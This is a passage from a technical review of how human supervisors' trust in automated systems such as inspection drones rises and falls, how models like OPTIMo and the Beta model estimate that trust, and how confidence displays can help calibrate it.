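- **Time to recover:** the number of events after a failure before trust returns to its earlier level.
- **Area under the trust curve:** the sum, over all events, of the average of the ratings before and after each one. Dividing it by the number of events gives the average level of trust.

Suppose two supervisors each watch ten flights, one of which goes wrong. Each supervisor's trust starts at 60, rises 2 points after a good flight and falls 12 after a bad one.

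| | Bad flight is the 2nd | Bad flight is the 9th |
|---|---|---|
| Trust just before the bad flight | 62 | 76 |
| Trust just after it | 50 | 64 |
| Trust after the 10th flight | 66 | 66 |
| Ratio of loss to gain | 6 | 6 |
| Time to recover | 6 flights | Not recovered by the 10th flight |
| Area under the curve | 581 | 679 |
| Average trust | 58.1 | 67.9 |

A questionnaire given only after a system has finished operating can miss earlier changes in trust. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, made a robot less reliable at different points in a run. The drops affected people's trust, as well as how often and when they switched between the robot's modes of autonomy. In 2013, Desai's team measured trust during the run as well as afterwards. Early drops in reliability reduced trust at the time, but the questionnaire after the run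 did not show this loss.

The 2013 experiment also found that telling people the robot's confidence level changed when they took control, independently of their trust. This is another reason not to infer trust from a log of takeovers alone.

Each measure has a weakness. A ratio based on one failure gives little information about how someone will react to the next. The area depends on the starting level and the number of flights, so only records of similar length are comparable. If someone's trust has not recovered when the record ends, the analyst should report that and keep the person in the analysis, since excluding the slowest recoveries would make the average recovery look too fast.

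Trust can recover too quickly after a failure. If a collision revealed that the drone cannot see thin cables, six flights over open water should not return a supervisor's trust to its old level, because those flights did not test the drone's ability to detect cables.

### Failures and hand-overs in automated driving

Kraus and colleagues used a simulator to study people's first hour or so with a self-driving car. In their first experiment, 31 people travelled along a motorway in a car that could overtake by itself, and played Tetris while it drove. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven overtakes and after each take-over request, in which the car asked them to take control because it had reached the limits of what it was designed to handle. For 16 of the participants, the car also malfunctioned halfway through, gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the roadside.

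A second experiment, with 47 people, left out the take-over requests and tested whether information given beforehand would reduce the effect of a malfunction. The table combines the two groups' averages for the first take-over request.

| Event | Trust before | Trust just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First take-over request, all drivers | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction, first experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
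| Second take-over request, no earlier malfunction | 5.72 | 5.12 | 5.02 |
| Second take-over request, after a malfunction | 5.99 | 5.80 | 5.50 |
| Malfunction without information, second experiment | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction with information, second experiment | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust rose during uneventful driving. It fell steeply after a malfunction but recovered within one overtake. By the last overtake, drivers who had experienced a malfunction trusted the car about as much as those who had not. However, the malfunction was mild, the danger was simulated, and the researchers did not test repeated or dangerous failures.

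The second take-over request reduced trust for longer, and trust was still falling at the final rating. Kraus and colleagues had expected a temporary dip. They could not tell whether repeated requests damage trust permanently or whether drivers only needed more time to recover.

Drivers in the informed group had learned that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse the car's sensors and trigger an emergency stop, and they had experienced one in practice. Their trust barely fell when the car stopped this way again. The information also did not significantly reduce their trust before the drive, which should reassure an organisation that hesitates to tell new supervisors about the drone's weaknesses.

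That result needs replication. The two groups that experienced a malfunction had only 11 and 12 members. The researchers also tested for a dip in each group separately, and finding a significant dip in only one does not establish that the groups differ. The informed drivers had both heard about the malfunction and practised it, so either could have helped.

### Perception errors and decision errors

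Researchers have suggested that failures caused by the machine itself reduce trust more than failures caused by its surroundings. The driving results support this only to a limited extent. The malfunction lowered trust by 0.63 points, compared with 0.24 for the first take-over request, which the car made because of the road. But the second request lowered trust by 0.60 points among drivers who had seen no malfunction. The two events also differ in more than their cause, because a malfunction is sudden and a take-over request is an orderly hand-over.

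Even a firm finding about internal and external causes would not show whether perception errors or decision errors reduce trust more. If glare hides a rope from the drone, the supervisor may blame the glare, or may blame the drone because its camera can't handle glare. If the drone detects the rope correctly but chooses a bad detour, the drone is easier to blame. On this reasoning, decision errors would reduce trust more.

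However, perception errors may reduce trust more than decision errors because people tend to discover them through bad outcomes, even if they judge the two kinds of error equally harshly. If the drone fails to detect a rope, the first sign may be a collision. If it detects the rope but proposes a poor detour, the map shows both, and the supervisor can intervene before anything happens.

None of these experiments directly compares perception errors with decision errors. An organisation could do so by showing supervisors a recording of the same near miss. Half would see a display showing that the drone never detected the rope, and the other half would see one showing that it detected the rope but left too little room. Because the flight path and outcome would be identical, any difference in how the two groups adjusted their trust would come from the kind of error.

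### Three types of trust curve

Guo and Yang divided the 39 people whose ratings they analysed into three groups. Bayesian decision makers adjusted their trust gradually, disbelievers trusted the drones very little throughout, and oscillators swung between high and low trust. "Bayesian" refers to the standard mathematical rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence.

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types among 130 people. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while an automated detector warned them of people in drone photographs. They could accept the warning or switch screens to check the photographs, but switching made their steering somewhat worse. The detector was right only 62 to 70 per cent of the time. After each of 100 trials, participants learned whether it had been right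 and rated their trust.

Chung and Yang grouped people by their average level of trust and by how far their ratings departed from a model of gradual adjustment.

| Type | People | Followed the detector without checking | Checked the photographs | Average total score, out of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision maker | 91 | 42% | 51% | 1,082 |
| Disbeliever | 25 | 18% | 78% | 963 |
| Oscillator | 14 | 40% | 54% | 1,087 |

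The disbelievers had some reason to be cautious, since the detector was wrong about a third of the time. They found threats about as well as the others but steered worse, so the extra checking lost them more points than it gained. They were also more confident in their own performance than the Bayesian decision makers were.

Before the task, participants completed questionnaires on 28 personal characteristics, and the three types differed on seven. Disbelievers expected less benefit from autonomous systems and were less inclined to believe that automation works almost perfectly. They also tended to score higher on neuroticism, which is how readily a person feels anxious or upset. Oscillators scored higher than one or both of the other types on positive mood, extraversion, intellect (a trait of imagination and wide interests) and belief in distinct gender roles. The types did not differ significantly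 in general propensity to trust machines, the characteristic an organisation would be most likely to measure.

With 28 comparisons, one or two would probably reach significance by chance, and the oscillators' profile is based on only 14 people. Chung and Yang used the seven characteristics to predict each person's type and were right 70 per cent of the time on people whose data they had held back. But 91 of the 130 participants were Bayesian decision makers, so putting everyone in that group would also be right 70 per cent of the time across the whole sample. Their method did identify some disbelievers and oscillators, whom that approach would miss. Even so, an organisation would learn more from a supervisor's ratings over the first few dozen flights than from a personality test. It should not use such a test to decide who may supervise.

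### From one task to the next, and over months

A supervisor who has watched the drone inspect steel may also have to judge it when it starts surveying a road. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how much people's beliefs about an AI carry over from one task to another. Its 240 participants used a simulated AI assistant for three tasks in varying order, with ten trials in each. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time when checking grammar, 60 per cent when planning travel and 90 per cent when answering questions about pictures. After every trial, participants estimated the chance that its next answer would be right.

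People carried part of their estimate of the assistant from one task to the next. If one person's estimate at the end of a task was ten points higher than another's, that person's first estimate for the next task was three to four points higher on average. People therefore gave an assistant some undeserved credit for grammar when it had just done well with pictures.

The complete reset of trust that Biswas and colleagues treat as the rational standard is too strict. Participants knew they were dealing with the same assistant, and someone careless at one task is often careless at another, so some carry-over would be sensible until they had seen how the assistant performed on the new task. Carry-over is risky when the tasks depend on different abilities, as detecting cables and measuring potholes may.

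A supervisor spends much longer with a drone than thirty trials take, but there is much less evidence covering months of use. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The share who used AI daily rose from 11 of 21 to 22 of 23. In the last survey, on the hardest kind of problem, respondents' belief that their answers were correct exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points.

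This pattern is consistent with people relying on AI more without becoming better at judging it. But the respondents changed between surveys, which could explain some of the rise in daily use. Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests and describe the study as a pilot. They also did not record how trust changed after particular successes and errors, so their results cannot show whether the three regularities hold over months.

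### Whether strong reactions to errors are irrational

Researchers often call the larger effect of failures a "negativity bias", which implies that people overreact. But when someone expects success, a failure is more informative, and the rule for Bayesian updating shows by how much. In the form that Biswas and colleagues use,

change in expected success rate = (outcome − expected success rate) ÷ n

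where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and n is the number of cases behind the belief, including the new one. Some of those cases may be imaginary, standing for the strength of the person's opinion before they saw any evidence. With n = 20, the rule gives these changes in percentage points:

| Expected success rate | After a success | After a failure | Ratio of loss to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
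| 50% | +2.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 70% | +1.5 | −3.5 | 2.3 |
| 80% | +1.0 | −4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | +0.5 | −4.5 | 9 |

A supervisor who expects the drone to succeed nine times in ten should therefore react nine times as strongly to a failure as to a success. The ratios of 2.6 and 3.1 in the picture-memory experiment are appropriate for someone who expected the aid to be right about three times in four. The aids were right 80 per cent of the time on average, so those ratios don't indicate overreaction.

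Chung and Yang's results support this explanation. They estimated how heavily each person weighted successes and failures, separately from the effect of their expectations. Among the Bayesian decision makers, the average weight was 2.21 for a success and 1.88 for a failure. With that group's average starting values, a first failure would still lower trust about 1.5 times as much as a first success would raise it, because trust started above 50 per cent. The disbelievers, by contrast, gave failures a weight of 6.48 and successes 0.43, which looks much more like a real bias.

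Biswas and colleagues found that participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but by only about half as much as the Bayesian rule required. This figure combines successes and failures, so people could have reacted too weakly to successes and about correctly to failures. Biswas and colleagues also cite earlier research on "algorithm aversion", in which a few visible errors reduced trust by more than Bayesian updating would justify.

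There are two further reasons for caution. First, a trust rating is not an estimate of a success rate, and it may reasonably fall further after a failure that could have hurt someone. Second, the Bayesian rule predicts a much larger ratio for people who expect 90 per cent success than for people who expect 70 per cent, but the picture-memory experiment found no significant difference between its groups. The experiment had 75 people in three groups, which may have been too few to detect a difference.

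The effect of outcomes is harder to justify. People lost more trust when they followed the aid's bad advice than when they resisted it, although the aid was equally wrong. If anything, the people who gave up a correct answer were probably less sure of it, which suggests that the question was harder and the aid's error more excusable. Comparing the aid with oneself makes more sense. Someone who got a question wrong has reason to think it was hard, and answering a hard question correctly is better evidence of the aid's ability.

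Bayesian updating also explains why trust settles, since each new case changes the estimate less as the number of cases grows. But this form of the rule assumes that the system's reliability never changes. Suppose a supervisor has watched 500 approaches, of which 93 per cent went well, when a software update lowers the success rate to 77 per cent. After another 100 approaches, a supervisor who counted every case equally would still expect about 90 per cent to go well. Reacting more strongly to the recent failures would bring the estimate closer to the true rate, so when failures suddenly become more common, a supervisor should give the latest flights more weight than earlier ones.

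## Estimating trust in real time from the system's record

An organisation can tell whether a supervisor has adjusted to a drone's latest failures only if it knows how much the supervisor trusts the drone at the time. Asking after every approach would interrupt the work, and the supervisor would have least time to answer when the drone was in difficulty. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, asked people only to press a button during a task to report whether their trust in a robot had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Several still pressed the wrong button by accident and said they found it hard not to answer hastily.

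The drone's log already records how each approach went and when the supervisor took over. A trust model uses a record like this to estimate the trust rating the supervisor would give if asked. It can work from the causes of trust, since successes tend to raise it and failures to lower it, or from its effects, since a supervisor who keeps taking over probably trusts the drone less. Most models need some real ratings first, so that engineers can measure how strongly people react to successes and failures.

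### Lee and Moray's time-series model

Lee and Moray developed an early trust model from their experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, give its equation, which in slightly different notation is

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t − 1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t − 1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t − 1) + e(t)

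Here t is the trial number and e is random variation. A₁ and A₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust, and the three φ terms set how much carries over from the previous trial. Suppose φ₁ is 0.8, the other two φ terms are zero, and a fault lowers trust by 2 points on a ten-point scale. The fault still lowers trust by 1.6 points on the next trial and by about 1 point on the third trial after the fault.

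The equation is linear, so a fault has the same effect on the estimate whether it occurs early or late and whether trust is high or low. A long run of faults can therefore push the estimate below the bottom of the scale, and engineers have to set it to the minimum when that happens.

A related model in Lee's dissertation combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases to predict how much operators used three automatic controllers. It accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in use. Operators also monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Both findings support treating behaviour as evidence of trust, although a log of takeovers does not record self-confidence.

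### OPTIMo: trust as a hidden variable

OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model that Xu developed with Gregory Dudek, combines performance with behaviour. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities that a program recalculates over time. Trust is a hidden variable, meaning that the program never observes it directly, so the program keeps a probability for each possible level of trust between 0 and 1.

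As a simplified example of the inference, suppose a supervisor's trust is either high or low, with equal probability, and the supervisor takes over in 10 per cent of approaches when trust is high and 60 per cent when it is low. After a takeover, the probability that trust is low rises from 50 to 86 per cent (0.6 ÷ 0.7). If the supervisor leaves the drone alone, that probability falls to 31 per cent (0.4 ÷ 1.3). But if the supervisor took over only because the client wanted to see a different part of the bridge, the takeover is not evidence about trust, and the probability should stay at 50 per cent.

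OPTIMo does this for about 300 levels of trust, every few seconds. It first moves the estimate forward according to the robot's performance:

expected trust = previous trust + w₀ + w₁ × performance + w₂ × change in performance

It spreads some probability around this value, because people do not react identically each time. It then gives more weight to the levels of trust that best explain what the supervisor did:

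P(takeover) = S(v₀ + v₁ × trust + v₂ × change in trust + v₃ × outside reason)

The function S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. "Outside reason" is 1 if the supervisor took over for another purpose, such as switching to a new target, and 0 otherwise. If the supervisor also answers a question about trust, the program uses the answer in the same way.

Engineers fit the weights separately for each person. For one participant in Xu's study, trust rose by 0.0064 in every three seconds of good performance, fell by 0.0118 in the first three seconds of a failure, and fell by a further 0.0089 in each three seconds that the failure lasted. When this person's trust was steady and they had no outside reason to take over, the fitted chance of a takeover was 99.6 per cent at a trust level of 0.80 and almost zero at 0.90. A single takeover could therefore rule out a wide range of high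 trust levels.

OPTIMo assumes that a person's weights stay the same, that the previous level of trust reflects everything relevant that came before it, and that engineers can list the outside reasons for taking over. It also depends on the robot's estimate of its own performance. Xu's robot followed boundaries in the terrain, such as coastlines, and recorded a failure when its software could not produce a steering command. An inspection drone that never detects a rope would record no such failure, so the supervisor's reaction would be OPTIMo's only evidence of the error.

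How often people intervene may not change when their trust does. When Xu's participants repeated a scenario, their trust ratings changed noticeably, but they intervened about as often as before.

### Guo and Yang's Beta model

Guo and Yang use only the record of successes and failures. They represent trust by a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The estimate of trust is the mean of the curve:

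trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. In the example below, a starts at 60 and b at 40, and the amounts are 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. These two amounts come from an illustration in Guo and Yang's paper, not from measurements of real people.

| Record | a | b | Estimated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first approach | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
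| One success | 80 | 40 | 0.67 |
| One failure instead | 60 | 90 | 0.40 |
| 90 successes and 10 failures | 1,860 | 540 | 0.775 |
| The same, then one more failure | 1,860 | 590 | 0.759 |
| The same 100 approaches, then 27 failures in a row | 1,860 | 1,890 | 0.496 |

A failure on the first approach lowers trust by 20 points out of 100, while the same failure after 100 approaches lowers it by less than two. Adding to a or b thus reproduces the three regularities in how trust changes: trust depends on its earlier level, usually changes more after failures than after successes, and settles with experience.

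If the drone succeeds with a constant probability r, the starting values eventually stop mattering and trust settles at

20r ÷ (20r + 50(1 − r)).

Settled trust is 0.78 for a drone that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, 0.62 for one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time and 0.48 for one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. It matches r only when the gains are equal. If a trust rating of 0.78 means that the supervisor expects 78 successes in 100, the unequal gains cause undertrust that more experience will not remove.

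People's actual gains can also make trust settle above the system's reliability. Guo and Yang found that failures had the larger gain for most participants, but the Bayesian decision makers in Chung and Yang's later study weighted successes slightly more heavily. With their average weights, trust in a drone that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would settle at 0.91. An organisation should therefore fit the gains to its own supervisors before deciding whether to correct for too much trust or too little.

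The formula also responds slowly to sudden changes when the drone has a long record. Suppose that after the first 100 approaches a damaged camera cuts the drone's success rate to 50 per cent. Under the formula, trust should eventually settle at 0.29, but it would take another 88 approaches to fall to 0.50. Starting from 60 and 40, without the long record, it would take only two approaches.

The model responds slowly because, like the Bayesian rule, it assumes constant reliability and does not account for the order of events. Ten failures scattered over 100 approaches and ten in a row at the end both give an estimate of 0.775. A supervisor who has just watched ten consecutive failures would probably give a lower rating. If supervisors react as slowly as the model, they will overtrust the damaged drone. If they react faster, the estimate will be too high, and a manager may try to correct overtrust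 that does not exist.

Engineers could make old evidence fade, for instance by multiplying a and b by 0.95 before each update. With a 90 per cent success rate, a and b would then stay around 360 and 100. Trust would still average about 0.78, but five failures in a row, rather than 27, would bring it below 0.5. However, trust would never fully settle, since even after a thousand approaches one failure would lower it by about 0.08. Engineers would need ratings from a particular group of supervisors to tell whether 0.95 suits that group.

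Engineers could use the same arithmetic to track trust in perception and trust in decisions separately, with a pair of numbers for each. A missed rope would add to b for perception, and a bad detour around a rope that the drone had detected would add to b for decisions. Engineers could fit the gains to supervisors' answers to the two questions about perception and decisions. The arithmetic would have to change for a supervisor whose trust has low functional specificity, meaning that it differs little between the system's functions.

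### How accurate the estimates are

Guo and Yang tested their model on ratings that Yang and colleagues published in 2017 from the surveillance task with four simulated drones. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, over about an hour. Guo and Yang analysed the ratings from the 39 people whose detector gave simple alerts, and counted each detection as a success or a failure.

They predicted each person's ratings in turn. They first estimated the person's starting values and gains from the other 38 people's data, then refined the estimate using the person's own first ten ratings and one further rating every ten trials. They measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. On a scale from 0 to 1, this error averaged 0.072 for the Beta model, 0.101 for the time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo.

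This comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage because Guo and Yang modified both rivals to use only performance history, which excluded the takeovers that help distinguish OPTIMo from the other models. In Xu's own test, which included takeovers, the two rivals ranked in the opposite order. Twenty-one people each completed ten sessions, and Xu fitted the models to the first five and predicted trust in the rest.

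| Model | Error with 39 people, performance only | Error with 21 people, takeovers available to OPTIMo |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.072 | Not tested |
| Time-series | 0.101 | 0.32 |
| OPTIMo | 0.139 | 0.12 to 0.16 |

The error of 0.32 is for time-series models fitted to each person separately. Each model had only five trust ratings to fit, which probably explains some of the error. A single time-series model fitted to everyone, with an extra performance measure from outside the robot, had an error of 0.14. The two tests also used different tasks and people, so the columns cannot show which model is best. They do suggest that takeovers are worth including if the log has them.

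Guo and Yang present their model as a way to avoid repeated questions, but its error of 0.072 depended on asking a question every ten trials. They also tried other intervals, using ten training ratings each time.

| Trials between ratings | Approximate number of ratings in the last 90 trials | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.072 |
| 25 | 3 | 0.085 |

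Asking for trust ratings 15 times as often reduced the error by less than a third, so a few questions at safe pauses may be enough. Longer training helped even less. With a rating every ten trials afterwards, increasing the number of training ratings from five to 40 reduced the error only from 0.076 to 0.068. The results do not show how far the estimate would drift if the questions stopped.

The averages also hide large differences between people. The model predicted the oscillators' ratings poorly. Four people almost always reported very low trust, so their ratings had little variation to predict.

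### Unequal reactions, order and miscalibration

More recent models deal with some of these weaknesses. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, use a switched linear model, which changes equation according to how well the system is doing:

next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + G

Performance is the system's recent rate of success minus its long-run average. A, B and G take one set of values when this difference is negative and another when it is zero or positive, so bad and good performance can have different effects. Near the ends of the scale, further adjustments keep the estimate between 0 and 100.

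The model also allows for intermittent information. A drone with a poor radio link may report only important changes, and a supervisor may adjust its settings only occasionally. The model therefore takes a new reading only when the system's results or the supervisor's settings have changed by more than a set amount.

In the experiment, 51 people supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. They could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably. They also did subtraction problems at the same time. They reported changes in trust in steps of five percentage points, and the simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without reporting.

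Williams and colleagues sorted people into three groups. About a third lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, 8 per cent did the reverse, and 59 per cent were in between. Even in this middle group, bad performance had 2.7 times the effect on trust of equally good performance. A single equation for estimating trust across the whole population had a larger worst-case error than the group equations. The equations for the two smaller groups also had smaller worst-case errors than equations fitted to individuals. Williams and colleagues think the individual equations matched the first session too closely, because some people reacted differently in the second.

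If engineers can tell early which group a new supervisor belongs to, the supervisor could avoid giving a long series of training ratings. The experiment did not test this, because its predictions were for a second session with the same people. The equation fitted to the group that lost trust quickly is also puzzling. Its B was negative, which taken literally means that better performance lowered trust. The performance measure may have missed what these people were reacting to.

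To study the order of events, Dekarske and colleagues had 80 participants search a grid for odd circles alongside a simulated agent and rate their trust in it after each of 63 trials. Depending on its colour, the agent reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the odd circles it found. This capability changed from trial to trial for one group and every 21 trials for the other.

Their ARIMAX model predicts the next rating from the agent's capability, earlier changes in trust and the model's recent errors. They compared it with a regression that used only capability. The first two numeric columns show root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

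| Model | Capability changed every trial | Capability changed every 21 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on capability | 0.097 | 0.062 |
| ARIMAX fitted to the first group | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| ARIMAX fitted to the second group | 0.094 | 0.048 |

Each ARIMAX model predicted trust clearly better than the regression in the group it was fitted to. In the other group, one model was only slightly better than the regression and the other was worse. The regression had an easier test because it was always predicting the group it had been fitted to. Still, a model fitted to one schedule of successes and failures may not work under another. The prediction errors also appear to be for each group's average rating. Individual ratings were much more erratic, and capability explained only about a fifth of their variation.

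A manager may care more about whether trust is too high than about its level. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation*, Kaneko and Yamada (2024) predict overtrust and undertrust directly, one step ahead. They use dynamic structural equation modelling, in which researchers diagram which variables affect which others over time and estimate the strength of each link. Their diagram includes the AI's success rate, the person's success rate, the person's estimate of the AI's success rate, whether the person delegated the task, and whether the person had received a warning.

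In a task where people and a simulated drone looked for potholes, the model's predictions of whether people were overtrusting were correct 90 per cent of the time, compared with 57 to 59 per cent for three simpler time-series models. It raised no false alarms but missed 28 per cent of overtrust cases. Kaneko and Yamada checked these predictions on the same data they had used to estimate the model, which tends to overstate accuracy. In a driving task with 49 people, the model's accuracy was 98 per cent, compared with 83 to 85 per cent for the simpler models.

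In both tasks, the researchers knew how well the AI was performing at each stage, information that is missing in a working bridge inspection. An organisation that does not know its drone's detector has deteriorated cannot give the model the correct success rate, and the model may then show trust as well matched to performance just as overtrust begins.

Supervisors also learn from one another. A supervisor who hears that the drone hit a cable may start the shift with less trust, even though their own record with the drone hasn't changed. *TIP* (2023) extends trust estimation to teams of several people and robots. It draws on the reputation systems of online markets, where buyers can judge a seller by other people's dealings with that seller.

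### Testing a model before using it

Some researchers want robots to act on these estimates. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), for example, a robot infers a person's trust from their actions and considers it when planning what to do. An organisation should test a model on its own supervisors before letting the estimates influence the drone or decisions about staff.

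As with programs that read body signals, the test should use people whose data did not go into building the model. Holding back some flights by the same people makes the test easier to pass. The model should also receive supervisors' answers to questions only as often as it would in normal work. If supervisors will answer once an hour, a test with an answer every ten minutes will understate the error.

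Engineers then need a simple baseline to compare the model with. One option is a constant guess, such as the average of the supervisor's training ratings. Another is to repeat the supervisor's latest rating until the next one arrives, which works well once trust has settled. Guo and Yang compared their model with two other models but did not report a comparison with either baseline.

A constant guess can have a low overall error and still miss every drop in trust. In an invented example, a supervisor's trust is 0.75 after 95 of 100 approaches and drops to 0.40 after the other five, each of which went badly. Guessing 0.75 every time gives a root-mean-square error of 0.078, close to the Beta model's 0.072 in its test. The organisation should therefore calculate the error separately for the approaches that follow a failure, when it most needs the estimate.

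The trial should also include a change in reliability. Using recordings or a simulator, engineers could weaken the obstacle detector after the fiftieth approach without telling the supervisors. They could collect a trust rating after every approach but withhold most of the ratings from the model. If reported trust falls by ten points within three approaches and the model's estimate takes 20 approaches to fall as far, the model is too slow to give a useful warning. Repeating the trial with an improvement in reliability would show whether the estimate is equally slow to rise when trust recovers.

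If a model gives a range that should contain 90 per cent of ratings, engineers should also count how many fall inside it, because the range may be too narrow. With the illustrative gains of 20 and 50, the standard deviation of the Beta curve shrinks from about 0.05 before the first approach to less than 0.01 after 100 approaches. Real ratings could easily differ from the estimate by several times that amount.

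Passing all these tests would show that the model predicts the trust supervisors report, but not whether that trust is warranted. If the drone avoids a cable by luck, without detecting it, the log records a success, and the model may correctly predict that the supervisor's trust will rise. To find out whether the supervisor trusts the drone too much, the organisation still has to compare the estimate with separate evidence of what the drone can do, such as new tests.

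## Correcting trust while the system is running

Suppose such tests show that a supervisor trusts the drone too much in glare. A briefing at the end of the shift wouldn't help with the cables the drone encounters before then. To correct trust during a flight, designers have to decide what to show the supervisor and when. They also have to decide whether the drone should act on its estimate of the supervisor's trust, for instance by starting with easy work when trust is low.

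### Showing the system's confidence continuously

A supervisor who knows only that the drone handles 93 per cent of obstacles cannot tell which approaches need watching. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied the same problem in aviation. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only how reliable this aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, which showed the current level and how it had changed over time (Taylor, 2022, *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*).

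Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they judged the aid's accuracy better. The drop in stalls is stronger evidence than a change in trust ratings would be, because it shows that the display improved how the pilots flew. The comparison does not show whether the current level or the trend helped them.

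### What a confidence figure must do

Continuous figures help only if they are calibrated, so that the drone is right 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. Engineers can check this by grouping past approaches by reported confidence and counting how many in each group went well. Of 200 approaches at 90 per cent, about 180 should have gone well, though chance alone could put the count anywhere from 172 to 188.

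As with AI agents' stated confidence, calibration alone is not enough. The drone in the table performs as it did in the earlier example, mishandling 24 of 800 obstacles in clear light and 46 of 200 in glare. The supervisor checks every approach for which the drone states a confidence below 90 per cent.

| Display | Clear light | Glare | Approaches checked | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
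| Same figure everywhere | 93% | 93% | 0 | 0 of 70 |
| Correct for each condition | 97% | 77% | 200 | 46 of 70 |
| Too confident in glare | 97% | 92% | 0 | 0 of 70 |

The first display is calibrated, but it gives the supervisor no help in choosing what to check.

Undetected cables are harder to deal with, because the software may report high confidence that the way is clear. The figure for detection should therefore reflect how well the drone can see and how familiar the scene is. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, used an AI that gives each photograph of a skin lesion two scores, one for the likelihood of melanoma and one for how closely the photograph resembles the AI's training data. One photograph scored 98 out of 100 for melanoma but only 11 for resemblance, so the AI gave a decisive answer about an image unlike those it had learned from.

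The system should also show separate figures for its confidence in perception and its confidence in the chosen action, so that the operator can tell whether to watch the video because of a doubtful detection or examine the route because of a doubtful detour.

Another icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, offers indirect support. In it, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches each. Nine had a status display, which described the icing, nine had a command display, which told them what to do, and nine had neither. Accurate information from either display helped, but inaccurate information made pilots do worse than those with no display, especially when it came from the command display. A pilot who sees the diagnosis may be more likely to notice that it is wrong. However, the groups were small, and no group had both displays.

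Taylor describes a virtual-reality fighter cockpit that displays these kinds of information separately. One indicator shows whether the software classifies the aircraft's situation as offensive, neutral or defensive. Another warns of the next manoeuvre, and a third shows a separate assessor's estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. In early trials, pilots found the situation indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was difficult to compute.

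Taylor also found that the software revised its assessments several times a second, too fast for a person to follow, so the display had to smooth them. Smoothing delays what the operator sees. If a drone averaged its confidence over three seconds, it would fly about four metres at walking pace before the display fully showed a sudden drop. Designers could show drops in confidence immediately and smooth only the rises.

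### Exposing a model's limitations

A supervisor also has to know what can make the figures wrong. Ventura and colleagues tested whether explaining this in advance improves calibration. They recruited 418 people in the UK, none of whom needed medical training, to judge the skin-lesion AI on 15 cases. Each person first received one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two confident predictions
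- two unconfident predictions
- one confident and one unconfident prediction
- one of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output, even though the lesion was the same

For every case, participants rated the prediction's trustworthiness, its likely accuracy and their own trust in it. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and six indicators of the AI's real performance.

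The demonstration of limitations had a small and inconsistent effect. People who saw it differed significantly from those who saw no examples on three of the six indicators for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. The demonstration had no effect on a 30-item trust questionnaire after the task once the researchers allowed for earlier differences between people, such as propensity to trust. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no significant difference.

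Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were right. A supervisor who watches the drone reach or miss a gap gets much more feedback.

The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well people's case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introduction added about 3 percentage points. Part of that difference arose because the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others, so the distance between ratings and accuracy would have varied even if everyone had given the same ratings. The difference was much smaller for the trust ratings themselves, where the set explained 6.4 per cent of the variation and the introduction added 5.4 percentage points.

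### Giving cues only when trust is wrong

Continuous displays also take effort to monitor, and *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that this can raise people's workload. Designers can instead have the system stay silent until the operator seems to trust it too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, developed a method that detects this from the operator's choices, without asking about trust:

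1. Estimate the chance that the machine would do the next task correctly, and the chance that the operator would do it correctly by hand.
2. Observe which of the two the operator chooses. Choosing the machine suggests that the operator thinks it is the better of the two.
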